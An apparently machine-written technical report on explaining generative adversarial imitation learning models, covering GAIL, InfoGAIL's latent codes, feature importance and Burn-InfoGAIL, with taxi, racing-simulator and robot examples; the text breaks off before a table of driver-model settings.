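# Feature-importance and latent-code explanations in generative adversarial imitation learning

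## How adversarial imitation works, and two ways to explain the result

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recordings of an expert performing it. The expert may be a person or control software, and need not perform the task well. Ho and Ermon (2016) proposed one such method, now known as GAIL, in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. GAIL trains a neural network, the imitator, to act like the expert, and uses a second network, the discriminator, to measure how much the imitator's behavior still differs from the expert's.

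The finished imitator can copy the expert closely, but it is a long list of numbers, and nobody can tell from them why it chose an action. Some researchers have therefore given the imitator an extra input, called a latent code, that sorts the expert's behaviour into styles or sub-tasks. Others compute which features of the situation a finished imitator's choice depends on.

### States, actions and demonstrations

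After dropping off a passenger, a taxi driver has to choose where to look for the next one. Pan, Huang and colleagues (2020) studied this decision in *xGAIL*. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) also studied it in *cGAIL*, on the grounds that a good search strategy raises both the driver's income and the quality of service for passengers.

The state $s$ is the information the model receives about the situation at one moment, such as the cab's position, the hour and the traffic in the surrounding streets. The action $a$ is the direction the driver takes. A demonstration is one recorded sequence of states and actions. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, so $\pi(\text{north}|s)=0.7$ means that in state $s$ the cab goes north seven times in ten. The driver also has a policy, $\pi_E$, but nobody observes it directly. The recordings contain only the choices it produced,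 and the state contains only what the model's designers put into it, which may be less than the driver saw.

### Behaviour cloning and its compounding errors

The simplest way to train an imitator is behaviour cloning, in which the imitator learns to predict the driver's action from the state. With a small set of possible actions, training minimises the average of $-\ln \pi(a|s)$ over the recorded state-action pairs, which raises the probability of the actions the driver took. Behaviour cloning needs no simulator and no further help from the driver.

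The calculation treats every pair as independent of the others, but on the road each action determines the next state. Suppose the cloned driver turns one street too early and ends up in a district where the real driver never goes with an empty cab. The recordings contain nothing about that district, so the next choice is close to a guess, and a bad guess leads somewhere even less familiar. Errors compound in this way whatever causes the first one. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, lists several causes, including too few demonstrations, noisy sensors and a network too small to represent the expert's policy. An older remedy called DAgger lets the imitator drive and has the expert say what to do in each state it reaches, but this requires an expert who is available throughout training.

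Inverse reinforcement learning first infers a reward function that would explain the driver's behaviour (fares per hour less fuel, perhaps), then trains a policy to earn that reward. Because the reward ranks whole journeys, errors at single steps do not pile up in the same way. Many such algorithms are very slow because each time they revise their guess at the reward function, they solve a complete reinforcement learning problem, which means learning by trial and error from a reward. Ho and Ermon asked why anyone should learn a reward function when all they want is a policy that acts like the expert.

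### The state-action distribution

Their answer starts from a quantity that they call the occupancy measure and that is easier to remember as the state-action distribution. For a policy $\pi$, first add up the chances of finding the cab in state $s$ at each step:

$$d_\pi(s)=p_0(s)+\gamma\,p_1(s)+\gamma^2 p_2(s)+\dots$$

Here $p_t(s)$ is the probability that a cab following $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $t$, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later steps count for less. The state-action distribution is this total times the probability of the action, $\rho_\pi(s,a)=d_\pi(s)\,\pi(a|s)$. It measures how often a cab following $\pi$ is in $s$ and then does $a$. Its values add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so it is a probability distribution only after rescaling. It covers both where the cab goes, which behaviour cloning neglects, and what the cab does there.

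We can recover a policy from its state-action distribution using $\pi(a|s)=\rho(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')$. An imitator that matched the driver's distribution exactly would therefore choose actions as the driver does in every state the driver reaches. In states the driver never reaches, the formula divides zero by zero, so the distribution doesn't determine the policy there.

Exact matching is useless in practice. A finite set of recordings contains almost none of the pairs possible in a large city, and an exact match would forbid the imitator all the rest. Ho and Ermon instead minimise a measure of the distance between the two distributions, the Jensen-Shannon divergence. With $m$ for the average of $\rho_\pi$ and $\rho_{\pi_E}$, they define it as

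$$D_{JS}(\rho_\pi,\rho_{\pi_E})=D_{KL}(\rho_\pi\,\|\,m)+D_{KL}(\rho_{\pi_E}\,\|\,m),$$

where $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The sum is zero only when the two distributions agree. Theoretical work still describes GAIL in these terms, for instance *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026).

### The objective and the training loop

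Nobody can compute that divergence directly from a pile of recordings. GAIL estimates it by training a classifier. Write $D(s,a)$ for the discriminator's output, the probability that the pair $(s,a)$ came from the imitator and not from the expert. The discriminator's score is the sum of two averages, the first over the imitator's pairs and the second over the expert's:

$$V(\pi,D)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{imitator}}[\log D(s,a)]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log(1-D(s,a))].$$

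The objective of GAIL is then

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{D}\;V(\pi,D)-\lambda H(\pi).$$

The discriminator raises the sum $V$ by giving high values to the imitator's state-action pairs and low values to the expert's. With an optimal discriminator, $V$ equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence up to a constant, so lowering $V$ moves the imitator's state-action distribution toward the expert's. The term $-\lambda H(\pi)$ rewards randomness in the policy, where $H(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[-\log\pi(a|s)]$ is the policy's entropy and $\lambda\ge 0$ sets the weight.

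Training goes round a loop:

1. Run the current imitator in a simulator and record the states it reaches and the actions it takes there.
2. Adjust the discriminator so that $D$ rises on these pairs and falls on the expert's.
3. Give each of the imitator's pairs the reward $-\log D(s,a)$, which is large when the pair passes as the expert's, and adjust the policy by reinforcement learning to earn more of it.
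4. Return to step 1 with the new policy.

In step 3, an action gets credit for the rewards that follow it as well as its own. A turn into an unfamiliar district gets less credit, even if the turn itself looks like the expert's, because the pairs that follow it will not. This is how GAIL counters compounding errors. Ho and Ermon also limit how far the policy can move in one step, using trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), because the estimates of which way to move are noisy.

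In this report, $D(s,a)$ is always the probability that the pair came from the imitator. Half of the papers define $D$ the other way round. Santana points out that the original paper gives high values to the imitator, while most modern code gives them to the expert. When the expert gets the high values, the reward is written as $-\log(1-D)$, which is the same reward because the new $D$ is one minus the old.

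Ho and Ermon tested the method on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid figure run. They first trained the expert policies by reinforcement learning on a known cost function. On the harder tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of expert performance, on a scale where a random policy scores zero. On the humanoid task, it matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while behaviour cloning never exceeded 60%. Cloning did better on one task, Reacher, where it needed fewer demonstrations. GAIL also needed about as many simulator steps as training the experts had taken. These scores measure how well the imitator performs the task, but not whether it responds to the same features of the situation as the expert did.

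### Where GAIL stands now

*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) divides the methods that learn from recorded states and actions into two main branches, behaviour cloning and the adversarial methods that descend from GAIL. It describes the adversarial methods as still highly influential, but lists instability and sensitivity to settings among their drawbacks. One cause of the instability is the reward, $-\log D(s,a)$, which grows without limit as $D(s,a)$ approaches zero, so a small change in an overconfident discriminator can destabilise the policy. A weakness more relevant to explanation is that plain GAIL tends to blend different behaviours, such as passing a slow car on the left and passing it on the right, into a single policy that resembles neither. *InfoGAIL* (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017) added a latent code to GAIL for this reason.

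Robotics has shifted toward behaviour cloning. *Large Model Empowered Embodied AI* (2025), a survey, lists GAIL among the approaches to imitation but ranks cloning as the most important. *Towards Forceful Robotic Foundation Models* (2025) credits newer network designs, transformers and diffusion models, with reducing the need for reinforcement learning in imitation. *Training-Free Imitation Learning with Closed-Form Diffusion Policies* (2026), however, still names compounding errors as the weakness of cloning. Its examples of strong recent approaches are diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random one, and action chunking, which predicts several actions at a time. GAIL is therefore no longer the default way to build an imitator. This limits the use of latent-code methods more than the use of feature importance, which in principle works with any trained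 policy.

### Why neither network gives a reason

Like other neural networks, the imitator is hard to interpret because it turns a state into action probabilities through layers of arithmetic. *Interpretable Imitation Learning with Dynamic Causal Relations* (2023) observes that high performance does not make this mechanism transparent.

The discriminator looks more promising, since it supplies the reward, and a reward function is the sort of thing people offer as a reason. A short calculation shows what its output actually means. For one pair, the best discriminator maximises $\rho_\pi\log D+\rho_{\pi_E}\log(1-D)$, and setting the derivative to zero gives

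$$D(s,a)=\frac{\rho_\pi(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a)+\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an empty cab is outside the station. The driver's distribution puts 0.07 on going north from there and 0.03 on going south, while an early imitator's puts 0.02 on north and 0.08 on south. Then $D$ is about 0.22 for north and 0.73 for south, and the rewards are about 1.50 and 0.32. Because north has the higher reward, the imitator learns to go north more often, as the driver does.

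Suppose the imitator chooses exactly as the driver does at the station but arrives there twice as often, with 0.14 on north and 0.06 on south. $D$ is about 0.67 for both actions, and the reward for both drops to about 0.41. The reward drops because the imitator visits the station too often, not because either choice is wrong. Once the two distributions agree everywhere, a perfect discriminator gives $D$ = 0.5 for every pair, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes in its account of GAIL. Every action then earns the same reward of 0.69, so the reward no longer shows which actions the driver prefers.

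The reward in GAIL is thus a correction signal. It changes as the imitator changes, while the driver's reasons for going north stay the same. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not fully class GAIL as inverse reinforcement learning because GAIL does not recover the expert's reward function, and *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) cautions that the learned reward might not correspond to a true one. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis write that inverse reinforcement learning addresses why the expert acts, while other imitation learning addresses how. Much of GAIL's speed comes from not recovering the expert's reward function, which was the part of the older method that came closest to an explanation.

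### Two additions, and two kinds of explanation

A latent code changes the imitator itself, making its policy $\pi(a|s,c)$, where $c$ is an input that is absent from the recordings and that training encourages the network to use. If training goes well, one value of $c$ might produce a cab that waits near the station and another a cab that cruises the centre. The code then explains differences between stretches of behaviour, such as why these two cabs act differently in the same state. It does not show which features of the street made the cruising cab turn left.

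Feature importance addresses that second matter. It scores how much a model's output depends on each part of the input, and researchers can compute it after training without altering the network. In *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026) contrast such after-the-fact methods with models simple enough to read directly, such as small decision trees. They also draw the common distinction between global methods, which try to capture a model's overall logic, and local methods, which deal with its output at or near one input.

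A global explanation of an imitator describes what the network does across its inputs, for example which pattern of traffic most favours going north. A local explanation describes its behaviour in a single state, for example that at 6 p.m. outside the station, the probability of going north depended mostly on the traffic two streets away. xGAIL provides one of each. Either kind is faithful if it correctly describes what the model's output depends on. Matching the model's outputs is not enough, because two models can give the same outputs on every input tested and still rely on different features.

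The imitator and the driver may be related in this way. Pan and colleagues say their results show what makes a taxi driver choose a direction and which factors the driver considers, but they compute these results on a trained GAIL model. Does explaining the imitator also explain why the expert acted?

Suppose the driver goes north because a football match is about to end, but the state includes only traffic, not match times. Traffic near the stadium gets heavier at the same hour, so the imitator learns to go north when it does. A faithful explanation of the network's decision would name the traffic, even though the driver was responding to the match. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis review work on driving that considers hidden influences like this, including the driver's mood and the weather.

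Recording more would only partly help. If traffic on two parallel streets always rises and falls together, the driver may watch one street while the network depends on the other, and no recorded state will show the difference. A feature-importance method that blanks out one street tests the network on a state the driver never met, where the state-action distribution does not constrain the imitator. Latent codes have a similar problem, because a network can group the same demonstrations in more than one way, and the driver may not have had any of those groupings in mind.

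## InfoGAIL: one latent code for each demonstration

Plain GAIL blends styles such as passing on the left and passing on the right because it assumes that one policy produced all the demonstrations. Li and colleagues designed InfoGAIL to separate the styles without style labels, so that different latent codes produce recognisably different driving.

### A mixture of experts

InfoGAIL assumes that the demonstrations come from a mixture of expert policies $\pi_E^0,\pi_E^1,\dots$. Each demonstration starts with a state and a random code $c$ drawn from $p(c)$. The code selects one policy, which chooses every action in the demonstration. The recordings contain the states and actions but not the code. InfoGAIL tries to reproduce the mixture with one network, $\pi(a|s,c)$, which should pass on the left for one code and on the right for the other.

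Before training, the designer chooses the number of codes and their probabilities, which training doesn't change. Both choices affect what a code can mean. Suppose drivers pass on the left in 80% of the recordings, and the designer chooses two codes with probability 0.5 each. To match the recordings, an imitator that always passes on the left under code 1 must also pass on the left 60% of the time under code 2, because $0.5\times1+0.5\times0.6=0.8$. The two codes therefore can't simply mean "left" and "right".

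The model also cannot represent a driver who changes approach halfway through a demonstration. A later method, Directed-Info GAIL, removes this restriction by letting the code change during a demonstration.

### Why plain GAIL can ignore the code

Giving a network an extra input does not make it use that input. GAIL's discriminator receives a state and an action but never the code, so its score $V$ depends only on the state-action distribution of all the imitator's runs taken together. With $\rho_c$ for the distribution under code $c$, the discriminator compares the expert's distribution with the mixture

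$$\rho_{\text{mix}}(s,a)=\sum_c p(c)\,\rho_c(s,a).$$

Suppose the imitator has learned separate styles whose mixture matches the recordings perfectly. The policy $\pi(a|s)=\rho_{\text{mix}}(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\rho_{\text{mix}}(s,a')$, which doesn't depend on $c$, has the same state-action distribution and so gets the same $V$. The entropy term even favours this policy, because going left or right equally often is more random than always going left under one code and always right under the other.

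*InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2016) addressed the same problem in networks that generate images. A generator with a latent code can learn to produce the same distribution of images whatever the code is. *InfoGAN* therefore rewards the network for mutual information between the code and the output, and Li and colleagues adopted this remedy.

### The mutual-information bound

Let $\tau$ be the sequence of states and actions in one run of the imitator. The uncertainty about the code before anyone has watched the run is its entropy, $H(c)=-\sum_c p(c)\log p(c)$. For two equally likely codes and natural logarithms this is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The average uncertainty that remains after watching the run is $H(c|\tau)$, and the mutual information is the difference:

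$$I(c;\tau)=H(c)-H(c|\tau).$$

It is zero if runs look the same under every code, and it reaches 0.69 if each run gives its code away completely.

To work out $H(c|\tau)$ one needs $P(c|\tau)$, the true probability of each code given a run. Li and colleagues regard this as the obstacle to maximising the mutual information directly, so they train a posterior network, $Q(c|\tau)$, to approximate it. Writing out the conditional entropy gives

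$$I(c;\tau)=H(c)+\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{c\sim P(c|\tau)}[\log P(c|\tau)].$$

Now add and subtract $\log Q(c|\tau)$ inside the average:

$$I(c;\tau)=H(c)+\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{c\sim P(c|\tau)}[\log Q(c|\tau)]+\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[D_{KL}(P(\cdot|\tau)\,\|\,Q(\cdot|\tau))\big].$$

The last term is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is never negative. Dropping it leaves the bound:

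$$L_I(\pi,Q)=\mathbb{E}[\log Q(c|\tau)]+H(c)\;\le\; I(c;\tau).$$

A short lemma from Chen and colleagues lets training estimate the average without drawing codes from the unknown $P(c|\tau)$. Drawing a code from $p(c)$ and then running the policy with it gives pairs $(c,\tau)$ with the same joint distribution as taking a run first and then drawing a code from $P(c|\tau)$. Training therefore needs only the code used in each run, which is known.

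If $Q$ gives the correct one of two codes a probability of 0.95 in every run, the bound is $\ln 0.95+0.69$, or about 0.64. If $Q$ gives it a probability of 0.5 every time, the bound is zero. The bound falls short of the true mutual information by the divergence between $P$ and $Q$, so a low value can mean that the codes make no difference or that $Q$ is a poor classifier.

The bound measures how recognisable the codes are, regardless of what they represent. When Chen and colleagues trained a generator on handwritten digits with ten equally likely codes, the bound quickly rose to its maximum of $\ln 10$, about 2.30, while the same kind of network trained without the reward showed little mutual information. The codes largely followed the ten digits, and after each code was matched to a digit, they could be used to classify images with a 5% error rate. But the bound would also have reached 2.30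 if the codes had represented ten groups sorted by slant or stroke thickness, provided $Q$ could tell the groups apart.

### The objective and the training loop

InfoGAIL adds the bound to GAIL's objective:

$$\min_{\pi,Q}\max_D\;V(\pi,D)-\lambda_1L_I(\pi,Q)-\lambda_2H(\pi).$$

The weight $\lambda_1>0$ sets the importance of recognisable codes, and $\lambda_2$ takes the place of GAIL's $\lambda$. In practice, Li and colleagues replace $Q(c|\tau)$ with $Q(c|s,a)$, which estimates the code from a single state-action pair, because feeding whole runs to the posterior network would take too much computation, especially when every state includes an image. The bound remains valid because one pair from a run can't contain more information about the code than the full run does, but it becomes looser for habits that show only over a long stretch, such as alternating between left and right.

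Each round of training goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of codes from $p(c)$.
2. Run the imitator in the simulator with each code, keeping the code the same from the start of the run to the end.
3. Take equal numbers of pairs from these runs and from the demonstrations, and adjust $D$ as in GAIL.
4. Adjust $Q$ to give a higher probability to the code that produced each of the imitator's pairs.
5. Adjust the policy with TRPO, using the new $D$ and $Q$, and return to step 1.

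In effect, the imitator's reward for each pair is $-\log D(s,a)+\lambda_1\log Q(c|s,a)$. The second term lowers the reward by $0.05\lambda_1$ if $Q$ gives the true code a probability of 0.95, and by $3.0\lambda_1$ if that probability is 0.05.

The posterior network trains only on the imitator's runs, not on the demonstrations. The discriminator compares the imitator with the expert without using the code. No step compares one code with one expert, so the correspondence between them has to arise indirectly.

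Codes can also come to produce recognisable behaviours without expert demonstrations. For example, *InfoRL* (Hayat, Singh and Namboodiri, 2019) combined a similar reward with an ordinary task reward. A simulated four-legged robot received the same task reward for walking in any direction, and its code came to control the direction. A robot arm with two, three or four equally good goals went to different goals under different codes. Distinct behaviour under distinct codes is therefore weak evidence that an expert had several styles, and one also has to compare the behaviour under each code with the expert's.

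### Three circles

Li and colleagues first tested InfoGAIL on an agent that moves across a plane at constant speed and chooses only its direction. The state was the agent's last five positions. The unlabelled demonstrations came from three policies, each tracing a different circle-like path with some randomness.

The InfoGAIL paper compares behaviour cloning, GAIL and InfoGAIL, using the same network design and giving all three a code with three equally likely values. Only InfoGAIL had the mutual-information reward, so the comparison isolates its effect. The behaviour-cloning agent drifted off the demonstrated paths. GAIL's agent moved in circles but followed a kind of average policy that did not separate the three paths. InfoGAIL's agent followed a different path under each code.

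The plots support the claim that GAIL can leave a code unused even when using it would improve the imitation. Li and colleagues chose the colours of InfoGAIL's paths to match the expert's, and they state that the colours are not identifiable. Nothing in training determines which code goes with which circle. Later methods, Ess-InfoGAIL and Triple-GAIL, use labels to set this pairing.

### Turning and overtaking

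The driving tests used TORCS, a racing simulator. People drove the car to produce the demonstrations, and the imitator controlled steering, acceleration and braking. Its input was a camera image, the car's velocity and damage, and the two previous actions. Li and colleagues initialised the policy with behaviour cloning and added a constant reward for every step the car survived. They also replaced the discriminator's probability with an unbounded score, a technique from Wasserstein GANs that makes adversarial training less prone to collapse.

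The experiments used two driving tasks, each with 80 demonstrations of 100 frames and two equally likely codes. The driver took a bend on the inside or outside lane in one task, and passed another car on the left or right in the other. Early in training, the car often crashed and the code made no visible difference. By the end, the two codes produced clearly different paths with only a few exceptions. Li and colleagues also tested the first task with a code halfway between the two, which the network had never received in training, and the car still took the bend.

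They then gave the posterior network state-action pairs from the human demonstrations and checked whether it sorted them by the manoeuvre they belonged to. On the bend, it sorted almost all of them correctly. Overtaking was harder:

| Method | Trained with labels? | Expert pairs sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | No | 50% |
| K-means, which groups similar pairs | No | 55.4% |
| PCA, which finds the main directions of variation | No | 61.7% |
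| InfoGAIL | No | 81.9% |
| Support vector machine (SVM) | Yes | 85.8% |
| Convolutional network (CNN) | Yes | 90.8% |

This is the best evidence in the paper that the codes correspond to something in the human's driving. $Q$ had learned only from the imitator, yet its codes largely agreed with the two ways the human overtook, and it came within four points of an SVM trained on the correct labels. A person still had to decide which code to call "left", and the same network would score 18.1% if the names were swapped.

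The accuracy is for single pairs. Because $Q$ classifies each frame separately, it can assign different codes to frames of the same demonstration, even though the model uses one code per demonstration. Li and colleagues also selected recordings with two main styles and then allowed two codes, whereas an analyst with ordinary traffic recordings would not know how many codes to allow.

On the overtaking task, plain GAIL's car passed on the right and then, once ahead, swerved left. Li and colleagues attribute this to the discriminator, which scores one state-action pair at a time. The imitator has to match most of the expert's pairs, but they don't have to form a run that a person would drive. A late swerve supplies some of the "steer left" pairs that GAIL would otherwise lack. InfoGAIL reduces the problem by making the policy learn separate paths.

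The same property of the discriminator means that InfoGAIL could find styles where none exist. A driver might toss a coin to choose a side before each of ten overtakings, in states that keep no trace of earlier ones. An imitator that always passes on the left under code 1 and always on the right under code 2 produces the same mixture of pairs as this driver. The discriminator can't distinguish the two, and the split increases the reward from the posterior network. Someone reading the codes would wrongly conclude that some drivers pass on the left and others on the right. If each recording shows only one overtaking, even the full sequence isn't enough to distinguish a habit from a coin toss.

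Li and colleagues also report that InfoGAIL's car travelled an average distance of 1226.68 before a collision, compared with 1203.51 for the human, 914.45 for plain GAIL and 701.83 for behaviour cloning. These figures come from a separate experiment that tested the changes to the training procedure, using 20 demonstrations of 500 frames and no latent code. The policy that beat the human also had an extra reward for speed, and without it the distance fell to 1123.89. The result supports the training techniques but is not evidence of interpretability.

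Extra rewards also make the imitator's behavior harder to explain, because they train it toward goals the expert may not have had. In one failed run, Li and colleagues set the reward for avoiding collisions too high, and the car turned repeatedly to slow down behind the car in front.

### What a code tells us about one action

Consider a car closing in on a slower one, with two codes that are equally likely in this state. The probabilities are invented:

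$$\pi(\text{left}|s,c=1)=0.95,\qquad \pi(\text{left}|s,c=2)=0.05.$$

Without the code, the chance of going left is 0.5. With code 1 it is 0.95, so here the code matters a great deal. The inference also works backwards. If the car goes left, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(c=1|s,\text{left})=\frac{0.5\times0.95}{0.5\times0.95+0.5\times0.05}=0.95.$$

Seeing the action has moved the probability of code 1 from 0.5 to 0.95.

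On an open straight, both codes would keep the car in its lane with probability 0.98. Seeing it stay in lane doesn't change the probability of code 1, since $0.5\times0.98/(0.5\times0.98+0.5\times0.98)=0.5$. Knowing the code in advance wouldn't help us predict the action either. If the car passed someone on the left a minute ago, we may be 95% sure that it has code 1, but it would stay in its lane just as often with code 2, so "it stayed in lane because it is a left-passer" is false as a description of this policy.

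Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, capture this difference with the conditional mutual information $I(a;c|s)$, which measures how much information a code adds about the action beyond what the state provides. For a single state, the corresponding amount is the uncertainty about the action without the code minus the uncertainty with it. This is $0.69-0.20=0.49$ before overtaking and zero on the straight.

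They prove that a behaviour-cloning policy with a latent variable needs at least $\ln K$ of this information on average to reproduce $K$ equally likely options without error. They also find little of this ambiguity in standard simulated robot benchmarks, where a policy with one fixed action per state remains competitive. On such tasks a latent code can explain little, because the state already accounts for nearly everything the expert does.

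InfoGAIL's reward concerns a broader quantity, which splits into two parts:

$$I(c;s,a)=I(c;s)+I(c;a|s).$$

The first part is the information the state alone gives about the code. Once the car has pulled out to the left, the camera image is enough to identify the code, even if the policy would now steer the same way under either code. $Q$ can therefore classify a frame correctly even when the code has no influence on the action in that frame. The 81.9% accuracy combines both sources of information, so it does not measure how often the code changed the driver's next action.

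### Explaining an action by a code inferred from it

Suppose someone wants to explain why a human driver passed on the left. The recording doesn't contain a code, so they must infer one. They give the state and the action to the posterior network, which returns code 1 with probability 0.95. They then report that the driver went left because the driver belongs to style 1, whose drivers go left 95% of the time.

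The only evidence for style 1 was that the driver went left. If the driver had gone right, the same procedure would have given code 2 as the explanation, with equal confidence. Weighting the codes by their inferred probabilities raises the predicted chance of going left from 0.5 to $0.95\times0.95+0.05\times0.05=0.905$, but this improvement comes entirely from inferring the code from the action being predicted.

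The explanation would not be circular if the evidence for the code came from somewhere other than the choice being explained. If the driver had passed another car on the left earlier in the same demonstration, that choice would give code 1 a probability of 0.95, and the model would predict left at the next overtaking with probability 0.905. This is the same number as before, but the prediction can now be wrong. The coin-tossing driver would go left only half the time, so a series of such predictions would show that the supposed style does not exist.

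InfoGAIL draws a code at random at the start of each run instead of using this evidence to choose one. *Burn-In Demonstrations for Multi-Modal Imitation Learning* (2017) argues that a simulated car can therefore start with a real driver's speed and heading but continue in another driver's style.

The overtaking accuracy has a related limitation. Li and colleagues claim that their model can accurately anticipate human actions, but $Q$ receives the human's action along with the state. A test of anticipation would measure how well $Q$ identifies the manoeuvre from frames before the car starts to pull out. The overall accuracy combines those frames with the easier ones that follow.

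Explaining the imitator's behavior by its code need not be circular, because the experimenter chooses the code before the run instead of inferring it from the car's behavior. The experimenter can also return the car to the same state and change the code from 1 to 2. The probability of going left then falls from 0.95 to 0.05, which shows that the code influenced the network's choice. No one can run this test on the human driver, who may have no internal setting that corresponds to $c$.

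### Later tests of the codes

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis place InfoGAIL in their adversarial branch and list multi-modality as the problem it addresses. They compare the latent code to a mode switch and describe the resulting behaviour as controllable and interpretable. The comparison fits the evidence well, since changing the code changes how the car drives. It is harder to establish whether the code's values match distinctions in the expert's behaviour, and two papers from 2026 are relevant to this question.

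Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies*, apply the same kind of bound to diffusion policies already trained by imitation. Their posterior network estimates the code from the states a robot visits, not from its actions, because different actions can have the same result. For example, an arm with spare joints can bend in several ways while its hand follows nearly the same path. InfoGAIL's $Q(c|s,a)$ also takes the action as input, so two codes whose behavior differed only by a slight wobble of the steering wheel could earn the full mutual-information reward, although the discriminator would discourage a wobble absent from the demonstrations.

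In *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026) tested what happens when the designer chooses the wrong number of codes. They used Ess-InfoGAIL, a descendant of InfoGAIL that also receives a few labelled demonstrations. The experts were simulated robots they had trained to perform three or six distinct behaviours, so the right number was known. They scored the agreement between codes and behaviours from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match).

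On Hopper, a one-legged robot with three behaviours, Ess-InfoGAIL scored 1.00 with three codes, 0.58 with six and 0.42 with twelve. On Pusher, an arm with six behaviours, it scored 0.74, 0.90 and 0.62 with the same numbers of codes. Matching the number of codes to the number of behaviours gave the best score on all five tasks, though that score was only 0.45 on Walker, a two-legged robot. Mone and colleagues explain that with too few codes, demonstrations of the leftover behaviours contaminate the others.

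Their own method, CoMI-IRL, groups similar demonstrations before it trains any policy and does not need the number of groups in advance. On Reacher, in which a jointed arm moves its fingertip to a target, it found twelve groups where the researchers had intended six. It split each intended behaviour in two according to which way the elbow bent, a difference that was present in the demonstrations although the researchers had not asked for it when they trained the experts.

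Ess-InfoGAIL's policies mostly settled on one elbow position for each behaviour, with no code to select the other. For one behaviour, the elbow angle averaged 0.21 radians with a standard deviation of 0.52, so the same code produced different elbow positions in different training runs. Allowing twelve codes didn't recover the split. If six equally common behaviours were each split exactly in half, the result would score about 0.84 against the intended six. CoMI-IRL achieved that score, while Ess-InfoGAIL with twelve codes scored 0.54. The test was somewhat unfavourable to Ess-InfoGAIL, because Mone and colleagues had duplicated the labels for the six behaviours to fill the twelve codes, and those labels contained no information about elbows.

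## Burn-InfoGAIL: inferring a driver's style from earlier driving

*Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues, 2020) describes a traffic simulator for testing self-driving cars. Each scene starts from a recording, with every car at its recorded position, heading and speed, and an imitator then takes over some of the cars. If InfoGAIL draws the codes for those cars at random from four equally common styles, three in four of them will continue in a style that isn't their driver's.

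In *Burn-In Demonstrations for Multi-Modal Imitation Learning*, Kuefler and Kochenderfer designed Burn-InfoGAIL to prevent this. Their method infers the code from a few seconds of the driver's recorded driving, which they call a burn-in demonstration. This also avoids the circular explanation described for InfoGAIL, because the recording comes before the actions that the code is supposed to explain.

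### A majority vote over the burn-in

The posterior network $Q(c|s,a)$ still takes one state-action pair at a time as input. To get one code for a whole burn-in demonstration, Burn-InfoGAIL applies $Q$ to every pair and takes the most frequent code. If $Q$ gave the right code for 40% of pairs and each of three wrong codes for 20%, the right code would be the most frequent about nine times in ten over 50 independent pairs. In real demonstrations, consecutive pairs are a tenth of a second apart and closely resemble each other, so voting helps less.

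Each training run then goes as follows:

1. Take a recorded burn-in demonstration and find its code $c$ by majority vote.
2. Let the imitator take over where the recording stops, and give it $c$ for the rest of the run.
3. Adjust $Q$ to predict $c$ from the imitator's state-action pairs.
4. Adjust the discriminator and the policy, much as in InfoGAIL.

InfoGAIL draws the code from a fixed distribution $p(c)$ chosen by the designer, and $Q$ has to recover it. Burn-InfoGAIL uses $Q$ both to supply the code in step 1 and to recover it in step 3.

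### Imitation, style and entropy

Like the driving version of InfoGAIL, Burn-InfoGAIL replaces the discriminator's probability with an unbounded score, here called $f(s,a)$, which is high for the expert's pairs and low for the imitator's, the reverse of $D$. The imitator earns more reward when its pairs score higher. Let $\bar Q(c)$ be the average probability that $Q$ gives to code $c$ over all burn-in demonstrations. The objective has three parts:

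$$\min_{\pi,Q}\max_f\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{imitator}}[f]}_{\text{imitation}}\;+\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[-\log Q(c|s,a)]}_{\text{style}}\;-\;\lambda\underbrace{H(\bar Q)}_{\text{entropy}}.$$

(The formula printed in the paper swaps the roles of the policy and the scoring network. The signs here follow the paper's description in words.)

The imitation term makes the imitator's driving resemble the recordings. The style term is small when $Q$ can recognise the code from the imitator's driving. The entropy term is largest when all the codes occur equally often in the burn-in demonstrations. For four codes the maximum is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. In InfoGAIL the entropy of the code is constant, but in Burn-InfoGAIL it depends on $Q$, so training has to keep it high.

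Pushing the codes toward equal use suits recordings in which the styles are equally common, an assumption that Ess-InfoGAIL drops.

A training run ends when the car collides, leaves the road or reverses. If the rewards were negative, the car could get a higher total reward by crashing early, so Kuefler and Kochenderfer use a formula that keeps the reward positive at every step.

### Drivers with known styles

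The experts in the experiment were simulated cars on an oval track. Morton and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Simultaneous Policy Learning and Latent State Inference for Imitating Driver Behavior*, had built this test with four styles of driver. Each car's acceleration comes from a formula called the Intelligent Driver Model:

$$a=a_{\max}\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_{\text{des}}}\right)^4-\left(\frac{d_{\text{des}}}{d}\right)^2\right],\qquad d_{\text{des}}=d_{\min}+Tv-\frac{v\,r}{2\sqrt{a_{\max}b}}.$$

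Here $v$ is the car's speed, $d$ is the gap to the car in front, and $r$ is the speed of the car in front minus the car's own. The other symbols are settings, and a style is a choice of those settings. Morton and Kochenderfer used these:

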